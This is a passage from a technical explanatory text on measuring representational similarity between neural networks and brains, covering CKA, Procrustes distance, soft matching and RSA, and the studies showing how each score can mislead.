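After the nonlinear function, A's outputs still differ for all four objects, but B's are identical for a blue square and a blue circle, so no later layer can recover the difference. Linear CKA between the two networks falls from 1 to 0.63. A nonlinear function can therefore make two perfectly similar layers clearly different.

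A network also usually cannot produce a rotated ReLU layer by changing the weights before it. Rotating A's outputs after the ReLU by the same 45 degrees turns the blue square's activations from (0, 1) into (0.71, −0.71). A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so no choice of earlier weights can produce the −0.71. Reordering the neurons avoids this problem because it gives the same result before or after the ReLU.

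The next layer can still undo a rotation, so the reply remains correct about what is linearly readable from a layer. But it gives no reason to expect training to place the neuron axes at random. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis when something in the network encourages features to line up with its neurons. Word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, have no privileged basis, so a single coordinate is no more likely to be meaningful than any other direction. They add that even in layers with a privileged basis, features often fail to line up with neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) likewise traces privileged directions to functions such as ReLU, and offers a way to test whether a trained network's activations cluster around them.

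### Scores that compare neurons

A score can detect rotations if it allows only reorderings of the neurons. Permutation Procrustes replaces the rotation $Q$ in Procrustes distance with a permutation matrix $P$, which does nothing but reorder columns:

$$d_P(X,Y)=\min_P\|X-YP\|_F$$

For A and B, this distance is 2.17. It would be 4 if the two networks' neurons were completely uncorrelated. The ordinary Procrustes distance between A and B is 0.

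Permutation Procrustes needs two layers of the same width, because every neuron must have exactly one partner. Khosla and Williams removed this restriction with the soft matching distance, which borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest cost. They compare the neurons of one network to warehouses that send out material and the neurons of the other to warehouses that receive it. If the first network has $N_x$ neurons, each sends out $1/N_x$ of the total. If the second has $N_y$, each receives $1/N_y$. Moving one unit from neuron $x_i$ to neuron $y_j$ costs the squared distance between their responses to the inputs. The squared soft matching distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

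$$d_T(X,Y)^2=\min_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. A neuron can split its supply among several partners, so the method also works for unequal widths. When the widths are equal, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that at least one optimal plan pairs the neurons one to one, so the soft matching distance equals the permutation Procrustes distance divided by the square root of the number of neurons.

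The same plan gives an average correlation between matched neurons. Suppose a third network has one colour neuron and two identical shape neurons. Each of A's neurons sends half of the material, and each neuron in the third network receives a third. A's shape neuron sends its whole half to the two shape neurons. A's colour neuron sends a third of the material to the other colour neuron and must send the remaining sixth to a shape neuron, with which it has no correlation. The score is 5/6, or 0.83.

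A simpler method, semi-matching, would give a score of 1 in this case, because it pairs each neuron with its best counterpart and can reuse counterparts. Khosla and Williams point out that this reuse makes wide networks look similar to everything. In their example, a six-neuron network contains copies of two three-neuron networks that have nothing in common. Semi-matching gives each small network a perfect score against the large one, while soft matching gives 0.5.

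### Privileged axes in trained networks and brains

Khosla and Williams tested whether trained networks end up with unrelated axes by gradually rotating one network's activations and using the soft matching score to measure how well its neurons matched those of another. They chose a random rotation $Q$ and applied a fraction of it, $Q^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1. These rotations don't change CKA or Procrustes distance. If the original axes are arbitrary, the soft matching score should stay about the same too.

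It fell steadily instead, in both early and late layers, for image classifiers with different random starts, architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and training sets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The neurons of separately trained networks were therefore more alike than a shared geometry requires, although far from identical.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the question to recordings from several brain systems and to convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. Axes were consistent across individuals, across networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The researchers also found that the original axes had advantages, including fewer active neurons, less wiring to later stages and better generalisation under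 biologically realistic constraints.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the same method to 12 language models. They measured activations in the residual stream, the running total that each block of the model reads from and adds to. For each neuron in a target model, they used one set of sentences to find the best-correlated neuron in another model, then measured the pair's correlation on separate test sentences. They did the same with brain scans of people reading, treating each small volume of brain tissue as a neuron.

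| Target | Original axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses to 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses to 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. Rotation lowered the match in all 12 pairings of language models and for all 12 models in both brain experiments. The original axes also lined up better than rotated axes with individual linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, by 0.018 to 0.054 on average.

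The match between language models depends little on their particular axes. Random axes score 0.25, compared with 0.27 for the original axes, partly because each target neuron is matched to the best of many candidates. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it outperformed the original axes for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin. They call the axes partially canonical. They report that the original axes come much closer to the best achievable match in vision networks and the sensory areas of the brain.

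A rotation also makes the models' features harder to read from a few neurons, because it spreads the same information across more of them. De Varda and colleagues fitted linear readouts for the linguistic features, and in all 12 models the weights were concentrated on fewer neurons with the original axes than after random rotations.

It is less clear why the axes agree at all. *Contravariance Theory* attributes privileged axes to the constraints of the task. Hard tasks leave few good solutions, and when a network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, the task can constrain individual neurons too. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* proposes that such axes improve performance under similar constraints. It notes that networks with no knowledge of why faces or food matter to people still develop neurons selective for particular categories.

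The residual stream has no such function acting on each coordinate, so these explanations do not directly apply to it. In five sizes of the Pythia language model, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training (not statistically distinguishable from zero) and 0.014 after 143,000 training steps, so training creates most of it. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately, may be the cause, but they did not test this.

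### How the two kinds of score compare

Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with brain scans of people viewing 1,000 photographs, and found differences with a neuron-level score that a more permissive one missed. The permissive score, linear predictivity, measures how well a linear regression on one system's activations predicts the other's. It was similar for all the networks and visual areas. Soft matching, the neuron-level score, was higher for convolutional networks than for transformers as models of the ventral stream, the pathway associated with object recognition. It was also higher for that pathway than for the other two they examined, whichever classifier they used.

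Neuron-level scores do not always do better, however. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares seven scores on 35 vision models trained on the same ImageNet images. It groups the models into families by architecture and training method, and uses $d'$ to measure how well each score separates the families. $d'$ is the average similarity within families minus the average between them, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

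| Score | What it ignores or allows | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Compares pairwise similarities | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Ignores rotation | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Allows soft reordering of neurons | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Allows rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | Allows any linear map | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Allows any invertible linear map | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Allows nearly any invertible linear map | 1.02 |

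Among the scores that fit one network to another, stricter ones separated the families better. But CKA did slightly better than soft matching, even though only soft matching can detect a rotation. RSA did best, but Wu and colleagues used a version based on Pearson correlation between activation patterns, so a rotation could change its scores. Combining all seven scores raised $d'$ to 12.42. Part of that gain probably comes from the combination method, which strengthens links that several scores support and weakens isolated ones.

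A score can separate model families by picking up any consistent difference between, say, convolutional networks and transformers, so separating them doesn't show that it detects shared features. It is more relevant that CKA, RSA and soft matching agreed strongly about which pairs of models were most alike. Among vision models trained on the same images, pairs with a relatively high CKA also tend to have relatively well-matched neurons. This pattern comes from how these models train, and rotating one of the layers would destroy the match without changing the CKA value.

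## Strong directions that hide differences in weaker features

Two networks can get a near-perfect CKA or Procrustes score even when one encodes a latent feature that the other lacks. This happens when they share other features that account for most of the variance, because the scores discount or drop directions with little variance. Networks that differ only by a rotation, in contrast, still contain the same linearly readable information.

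### One shared feature out of two

This example uses colour, $a=(1,1,-1,-1)$, and shape, $b=(1,-1,1,-1)$, from the rotation example, and adds a third feature, $c=(1,-1,-1,1)$. The third feature is the elementwise product of the other two, and it separates red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares. Each list has a squared length of 4, and no two are correlated.

Network D has two neurons, with activations $10a$ and $b$. Network E also has two, with activations $10a$ and $c$. Both networks encode colour ten times as strongly as their other feature, but only D encodes shape and only E encodes $c$. Then

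$$X^\top X=Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}400&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}400&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the scores are

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{400^2}{400^2+4^2}=\frac{160{,}000}{160{,}016}=0.9999,\qquad \text{Procrustes similarity}=\frac{400}{404}=0.990$$

SVCCA usually keeps only the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance. Colour alone explains 400/404, or 99.01%, so SVCCA compares only colour and gives a score of 1. Without the cut, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.5, which is correct for networks that share one feature out of two.

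A linear readout recovers shape perfectly from D's second neuron but recovers nothing about it from E, because shape is uncorrelated with both of E's neurons. A small Procrustes distance limits how far two networks' readouts can differ. But the distance here is $\sqrt{404+404-800}=2.83$, and the whole shape signal has a length of only 2, so the limit still allows shape to be missing from one network.

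If colour is $k$ times as strong as the other feature, CKA is $k^4/(k^4+1)$ and Procrustes similarity is $k^2/(k^2+1)$:

| Relative strength of colour | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | SVCCA, 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 1 |

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived a rule for any number of directions. They used principal components, which are the uncorrelated directions of variation in a representation, ordered from the strongest to the weakest. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th component, and random noise of equal variance replaces the $k$th component and nothing else, then

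$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \text{Procrustes similarity}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

Losing a component with 5% of the variance lowers Procrustes similarity by about 0.05. CKA falls by an amount that depends on the square of the variance, and falls much less if other components are much stronger. The rule fitted five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys well.

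Cloos and colleagues also tested how high a score can go before the weaker information has to be present. They used gradient descent to make random noise increasingly similar to a neural recording, checking along the way whether a classifier could decode what the monkey was doing. In one dataset, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either colour or motion. Noise optimised for CKA reached scores near 1 while encoding the attended property less well than the real recording did. The score needed for good decoding also varied between datasets. On an angle-based version of Procrustes similarity, about 0.5 was enough for one recording and more than 0.8 was necessary for another, so there is no general threshold for a "good" score.

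### Deleting the weaker components of a language model

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran a similar test on BERT, a language model whose layers have 768 neurons. They deleted the principal components of a layer's activations one at a time, starting with the weakest, and compared what was left with the original. To measure how much useful information was lost, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from the activations whether a film review was positive or negative.

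They needed a standard for when a score had changed noticeably, and chose the average difference between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. For the last layer, the results were:

| Score | Components deleted before the change exceeded the seed-to-seed difference | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
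| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

By the time CKA detected the damage, only about 23 of the layer's 768 components were left, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Projection-weighted CCA detected the change much earlier. It averages the canonical correlations, giving more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activity.

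CCA's heavy weighting of weak directions is also a drawback, because noise makes some of them differ between seeds. When Ding and colleagues compared the seventh layers of two copies of BERT with different seeds, projection-weighted CCA put them further apart than it put the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA rated the other copy's seventh layer as closer than layers three steps away in the same network, and Procrustes distance did the same for layers four or five steps away.

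Ding and colleagues then compared the scores by how closely they tracked differences in behaviour. They took the network or layer that was most accurate on a test, used each score to measure how much every other one differed from it, and calculated the rank correlation between those differences and the gaps in accuracy.

| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
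|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Review probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and number of components deleted | Review probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |

CKA did best when the networks differed in layer depth and clearly worst when they differed in their weaker components. Procrustes distance was never far from the best. The third row also makes seed-to-seed difference harder to use as a standard, because copies of BERT that differed only in fine-tuning seed scored anywhere from near 0 to almost 60% on the misleading sentences. Some of what looks like noise between seeds is a real difference in what the networks do. None of the scores was very useful in the last row.

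This deletion is artificial, because networks do not normally differ by exactly the weakest 97% of their directions, but the experiment does show that those directions held information a simple classifier could use. By contrast, *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed only the strongest component from synthetic data in which the strength of successive components decreased gradually. CKA with the original data dropped from 1 to 0.27, and the Procrustes score dropped to 0.39.

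### A few inputs far from the rest

The strong shared direction doesn't have to be a feature like colour, which varies across all the inputs. A handful of inputs with very large activations can create one. Let $h$ be a list that marks these outliers, with 1 for each outlier and 0 for every other input, minus its own mean. Suppose that the same inputs lie a distance $t$ from the rest in both networks, in direction $u$ in the first and $v$ in the second:

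$$X=X_0+t\,hu^\top,\qquad Y=Y_0+t\,hv^\top$$

Here $X_0$ and $Y_0$ contain everything else about the two representations, and may have nothing in common. Since $u$ has length 1, the first Gram matrix divided by $t^2$ is

$$\frac{XX^\top}{t^2}=hh^\top+\frac{h(X_0u)^\top+(X_0u)h^\top}{t}+\frac{X_0X_0^\top}{t^2}$$

As $t$ grows, the last two terms vanish and only $hh^\top$ remains, a rank-one matrix determined entirely by the vector $h$. The same calculation for $Y$ leaves $hh^\top$. Since CKA ignores scale, it tends to 1 whatever $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are.

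The outliers don't have to be infinitely far away. Take 1,000 inputs and give each network 50 ordinary directions with a variance of 1, all of them uncorrelated with everything in the other network. An ordinary input then lies about 7 units from the centre. Now move the same ten inputs 100 units out in both networks, along a new direction. The squared length of $h$ is 9.9, so the shared direction contributes $9.9\times100^2=99{,}000$ to each network's sum of squares, and each ordinary direction contributes 1,000. CKA is

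$$\frac{99{,}000^2}{99{,}000^2+50\times1{,}000^2}=0.995$$

Procrustes similarity is $99{,}000/149{,}000$, or 0.66. Leaving out 1% of the inputs would bring both close to their values for unrelated networks.

Outliers of this kind occur in ordinary training. When researchers computed CKA between every pair of layers in very deep or wide image classifiers, they often found a long run of consecutive layers that looked almost identical. They called this pattern, which appears as a bright square on a heatmap, the block structure. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced it to a small group of images. In the layers inside the block, the first principal component explained most of the variance, and a few images had values along it that were orders of magnitude larger than the median.

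Within each training run, these dominant images looked alike. In one run of a 164-layer network on CIFAR-10 they had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same network they had white ones. Plain blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, but plain white images did not. The second network showed the reverse. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% most dominant images, the block disappeared in all three runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

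The high CKA values in these experiments are between layers of the same network. The dominant images differed between training runs, so CKA between the blocks of two runs was low. The experiments therefore confirm the mechanism, but they do not show outliers making separately trained networks look alike, which would require the same inputs to dominate in both networks. Nguyen and colleagues also studied large networks with small training sets, and smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10 had no block structure. Varying the colours of the training images reduced the block structure, and penalising the first principal component when it explained more than 20% of a layer's variance removed it without reducing accuracy.

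### Moving points and rewriting CKA maps

If the outliers appear in only one of the two networks, CKA falls instead. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved this for a representation $X$ and a copy of it in which some of the inputs have moved a distance $t$ in one direction. The proof uses the same limit as above. The copy's Gram matrix approaches a multiple of $hh^\top$, where $h$ now marks the inputs that moved, while the original's stays as it was. CKA therefore tends to the cosine between $XX^\top$ and $hh^\top$, which works out as

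$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs that stayed in place and $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of their activations. The ratio under the square root estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. If a single input out of tens of thousands moves far enough, the limit is normally close to zero, even though no other input has moved.

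Such a shift has no effect on a later layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues tested this on a nine-layer image classifier, using its activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in the layer before the output. They moved the activations for all the images of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA with the original fell towards 0, but a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for just one image also lowered CKA, but they had to be moved much farther. In both cases, CKA was low for representations that were alike in nearly every way that matters for the task, which is the opposite of the error with networks D and E.

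Their next experiment compared three networks: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise the same images with random labels, and an untrained one with random weights. In the first layers, CKA between the normal network and each of the others was fairly high, whether or not the networks had started from the same random seed. But the filters in the first two layers looked completely different across the three networks, and linear probes on those layers reached different accuracies. A likely explanation is that early layers, even untrained ones, preserve much of the arrangement of the images as raw pixels. The high scores would then come from the shared input images rather than from anything the networks had learned.

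Davari and colleagues showed that CKA scores can be changed almost at will. They continued training a trained network with two goals: to keep its outputs the same and to make the CKA values between its layers match a chosen target.

| Target for CKA between layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| High between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% |
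| Low between all layers | 85.4% |

Average accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images also barely changed. It was 66.0% for both the original network and the one with high CKA between all layers. They also produced networks whose CKA maps resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, all with at least 85.3% accuracy, and gave wide networks the CKA map of a narrow one, which removed the block structure.

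Stable accuracy does not prove that the layers kept all their latent features. Still, it is hard to believe that the first and last layers of a working classifier came to encode the same features while accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. The activations suggest a simpler explanation. In the last hidden layer of the network with high CKA between all layers, a group of images from one class had moved far away from all the other images. Training was not explicitly set up to create these outliers, but it did so because they were an easy way to raise the CKA score.

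Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, and that many applications may never encounter some of the changes they describe. They are more worried about networks whose training nobody knows or controls, such as models downloaded from the internet. That seems a fair reading of their evidence. The early-layer result needed no manipulation, but rewriting a CKA map takes deliberate optimisation. The rewritten maps therefore show what a high score is compatible with, but not how often ordinary training produces a misleading one.

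### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

This would matter less if networks encoded important features strongly and unimportant ones weakly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to output several features that were equally important by design. In the simplest case, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output gave the parity of four others (whether an odd or even number of them were 1). The network learned to compute both without errors, even on new data.

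In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Both played the same role in the computation, since the network read each out with a linear classifier. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used both features by shifting the activations along the direction for each one, which reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its other answers. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because its signal was weaker.

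By Cloos and colleagues' rule, this gap is large enough for high similarity scores to be misleading. If two networks had unrelated hard features, each lying along a single component, but matched in everything else, their Procrustes similarity would be about 0.95 and their CKA at least 0.99.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and the variance that this feature takes up keeps growing long afterwards, while the network learns the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest comes from the number of ways to compute a feature. A network has essentially one way to represent a copied input but several ways to compute a parity, and it can spread its variance over many intermediate patterns. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and counted all of these patterns,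 the gap disappeared.

A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it takes up. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network computed both without error. In transformers that produced several features in sequence, the earlier ones usually took up more variance near the output.

The bias does not always favour the simplest feature. Convolutional networks without residual connections represented an object's colour most strongly, as expected, but ResNets, which have residual connections, favoured shape, even though they learned colour first. Small networks trained with the Adam algorithm and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) slightly favoured the hard feature. These exceptions make the bias harder to correct for, because researchers cannot assume in advance which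 features a network will represent weakly.

The effect on comparisons between networks can be large. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes RSA comparisons between networks trained on an easy feature, a hard feature or both. The network trained on both looked very similar to those trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs. Ranking these networks by similarity would therefore separate some that do the same thing and group some that don't.

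They add that the high scores are partly right, since the network trained on both features does share the easy one with the network trained on the easy feature alone. Variance also affects further training. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of the two-feature network, using labels that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature if the predictions were reliable. This supports Kornblith and colleagues' argument for giving strong directions more weight. So a high CKA can be good evidence that two networks share the features that further training would pick up first.

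Switching to another score is unlikely to solve the problem. Cosine distances gave much the same RSA results as Euclidean ones, and Lampinen and colleagues expect soft matching to have a similar problem because it also depends on how strongly each neuron responds to each feature. A score that ignored variance and counted every direction equally would have a different problem, because most directions in a wide layer are noise. In the network with two outputs, at most two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the answers, so such a score would mostly compare directions that the network does not use.

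## Different input properties that produce the same geometry

Networks D and E scored highly because their difference lay in a weak direction. Two networks can also respond to different properties of the input without their activations differing at all, when those properties are correlated in the test inputs. If objects that are similar in shape are also similar in colour, a network that responds only to shape arranges them in the same way as one that responds only to colour.

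*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "mimic effect" for cases where two systems represent different input properties but have the same geometry. It also describes a "modulation effect", in which the similarity score for the same two systems changes with the choice of test inputs.

Splitting network A into a shape-only network and a colour-only network, as before, shows both effects. Half of the test objects are squares and half are red. A share $m$ of them are red circles or blue squares, in equal numbers, and the rest are red squares or blue circles. The correlation between the two neurons is $1-2m$, so linear CKA is $(1-2m)^2$ and Procrustes similarity is $|1-2m|$:

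| Red circles and blue squares among the inputs | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The networks are the same in every row, and neither ever responds to the other's property.

The values of the two properties match here, but the properties only need to give the same pattern of similarities. Dujmović and colleagues give the example of one system that responds to objects' shininess and another that responds to their overall shape. Both place a glossy balloon near a light bulb and far from a dog. The researchers call such a pair of properties a second-order confound.

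### Two known functions and two datasets

Their first study used two simple similarity functions. One is an RBF kernel, which depends on the straight-line distance between two inputs. The other is the cosine of the angle between them, as seen from the origin. Each of the two datasets had two clusters of 50 points. In one dataset, the clusters stood for birds and bicycles and were centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1). In the other, they stood for dogs and aeroplanes and were centred at (1, 1) and (8, 8).

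The centres are 9.9 units apart in both datasets. The cosine between them is 0.25 for birds and bicycles but 1 for dogs and aeroplanes, because (1, 1) and (8, 8) lie in the same direction from the origin. Cosine similarity and the RBF kernel therefore both separate birds from bicycles, and their tables of similarities correlated strongly on that dataset. Only the RBF kernel separates dogs from aeroplanes, and the correlation there was low.

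Two networks that use different features can still get a high similarity score if both map the inputs to the same two tight clusters. If a network maps every bird close to one point and every bicycle close to another, its centred Gram matrix is nearly a multiple of $hh^\top$, where $h$ is 1 for birds and −1 for bicycles, whatever property the network used to tell them apart. An accidental match should be less likely with more categories, since ten categories have 45 pairwise distances and two have only one.

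### A pixel that copies a network's geometry

The second study therefore used the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Dujmović and colleagues took VGG-16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. They then measured the distances between the classes in its last convolutional layer.

Next they added one pixel to every photograph, in a position that depended only on the class. A search program chose the ten positions by trying random placements and computing the rank correlation between the pixel distances and the class distances in the network. It kept placements that scored above 0.70 and adjusted them until they passed 0.90. For comparison, the researchers also searched for placements with near-zero and negative correlations. They made ten sets of positions of each kind and trained more copies of VGG-16 on the altered photographs.

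These copies classified photographs perfectly when the pixel was there and performed near chance when it was not. The normal network was equally accurate either way. The researchers then compared the last convolutional layers using RSA, on five typical images per class:

| Placement of the pixel | RSA with the normal network, pixel present | RSA with the normal network, pixel absent |
|---|---|---|
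| Copies the normal network's geometry | Near the ceiling, about as high as for two normal networks | Low |
| Uncorrelated with it | Much lower | Low |
| Negatively correlated with it | Lower still | Low |

The score depended heavily on where the pixel was, even though all the pixel networks had the same architecture, the same ImageNet training and an equally reliable pixel. Similar representations with different classifiers on top would not explain this dependence. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* reports no significant difference between the three placements when the pixel was absent.

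### Monkey and human visual cortex

The third study replaced the normal network with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects. The monkeys had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories, including faces, chairs and fruit. Networks struggled to learn from one pixel with so few images, so Dujmović and colleagues used a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels. They trained the patch networks from random weights so that features left over from ImageNet could not explain a match.

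When the patch positions copied the monkeys' geometry, the patch networks matched the cortex about as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the unaltered images (the difference was not significant, p = 0.38). They scored higher than that network when all 3,200 images were compared individually instead of by category averages. Patch networks whose positions were uncorrelated with the monkeys' geometry scored significantly lower, and those with negatively correlated positions scored lower still.

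In their earlier studies, the researchers chose the pixel positions using the geometry they wanted to imitate. A natural property would be unlikely to reproduce that geometry as well as a search program does. Their fourth study addressed this objection by choosing positions using only the hierarchy of the categories. The images, taken from a well-known comparison of human and macaque cortex, showed human and animal faces and bodies, along with natural and artificial objects. In one arrangement, the pixels for inanimate objects were near the top and those for living things near the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right.

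Averaged over five such arrangements, networks that relied on the pixel matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as normally trained networks did (p = 0.65 for the difference). Networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Natural properties often follow the same kind of hierarchy. For example, cats and dogs are more like each other than like ships in shape, colour and texture.

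Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from high RSA scores are probable as well as possible. The fourth study makes such mistakes more plausible but cannot show how often they happen, because the pixel was still artificial and its positions were still planned. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know whether such confounds explain any published result. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) provide some evidence from unaltered images. In the macaque data from the third study, they found that a good part of networks' success at predicting the neural responses came from the backgrounds rather than the objects. They measured prediction, not RSA, and the cortex may respond to backgrounds too. But their finding undermines the usual reading of the score as a measure of shared object recognition.

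### Why the argument extends to CKA and Procrustes distance

The last three studies measured only RSA. The extension to CKA and Procrustes distance is an argument from the formulas, not an experimental result.

If $D$ is the table of squared distances between a network's activations, and $H$ is the matrix that subtracts means, the centred Gram matrix is

$$K=-\tfrac12 HDH$$

Two networks with the same squared distances, up to a constant factor, therefore have the same centred Gram matrix up to that factor, and linear CKA is 1. Their activations must also be rotated and rescaled copies of each other, so Procrustes similarity is 1. In fact, any score $s$ that ignores rotation and uniform rescaling must treat the second network as a copy of the first, since

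$$s(X,Y)=s(X,cXQ)=s(X,X)$$

Nothing in these equations depends on which property of the input produced the distances.

The experiments used a different distance, $1-r$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between two activation patterns. But if we subtract each pattern's mean over neurons and scale the result to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between two patterns is $2-2r$, twice the distance in the experiments. A pixel network that perfectly reproduced the normal network's table would therefore have perfect CKA and Procrustes similarity to that network on the adjusted patterns.

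The geometries in the experiments did not match perfectly, and RSA used rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. CKA and Procrustes similarity also depend on the sizes of the distances, so those scores could have been lower. But a confound can raise CKA without reproducing every distance. Directions with high variance dominate CKA, so if the split between living and inanimate things accounts for most of the variance in both networks, a property that reproduces this split may be enough. The first study comes closest to a direct test, because it correlated two tables of inner products, which is almost the same calculation as CKA.

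Stricter scores have the same problem. If the test inputs are only red squares and blue circles, the shape neuron and the colour neuron have identical activations, so permutation matching also gives a perfect score. Dujmović and colleagues recommend using several methods, including CCA, SVCCA and CKA. This can reveal when two networks' geometries match only approximately, but no combination of scores can distinguish networks whose activations are the same on every test input.

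### Removing the similarity of the inputs

A different approach is to correct for similarity that was already present in the inputs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compute a table of similarities $K^0$ from the raw inputs and subtract as much of it as a linear regression can explain:

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K^0,K\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle}$$

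Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two tables. They do the same for the second network. They then remove any negative eigenvalues, since the results may not be valid Gram matrices, and rescale what remains before computing CKA.

One demonstration compared the first layers of image classifiers on 20 CIFAR-10 images. Two networks whose weights had been scrambled with random noise had a CKA of 0.99, while a network trained on ImageNet and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of 0.95. After the correction, the values were 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the order one would expect.

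They then compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each block of layers, they counted how many of these pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by shuffling the ImageNet network's weights or adding noise to them.

| Block | CKA: noise / shuffled | Corrected CKA: noise / shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
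| 2 | 94% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 3 | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 4 | 0% / 28% | 100% / 100% |
| 5 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4% |
| 6 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The correction helps in the first four blocks and does almost nothing after that. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers may really differ, because the two datasets contain different classes. They also acknowledge that the effect of the inputs may no longer be additive at that depth. Subtracting the similarities in the previous layer instead of those in the raw input improved detection in deep blocks, but it discards everything the earlier layers computed.

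Better detection of trained networks did little to improve predictions of their behaviour. Among 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, the rank correlation between dissimilarity and differences in accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 0.139 to 0.145.

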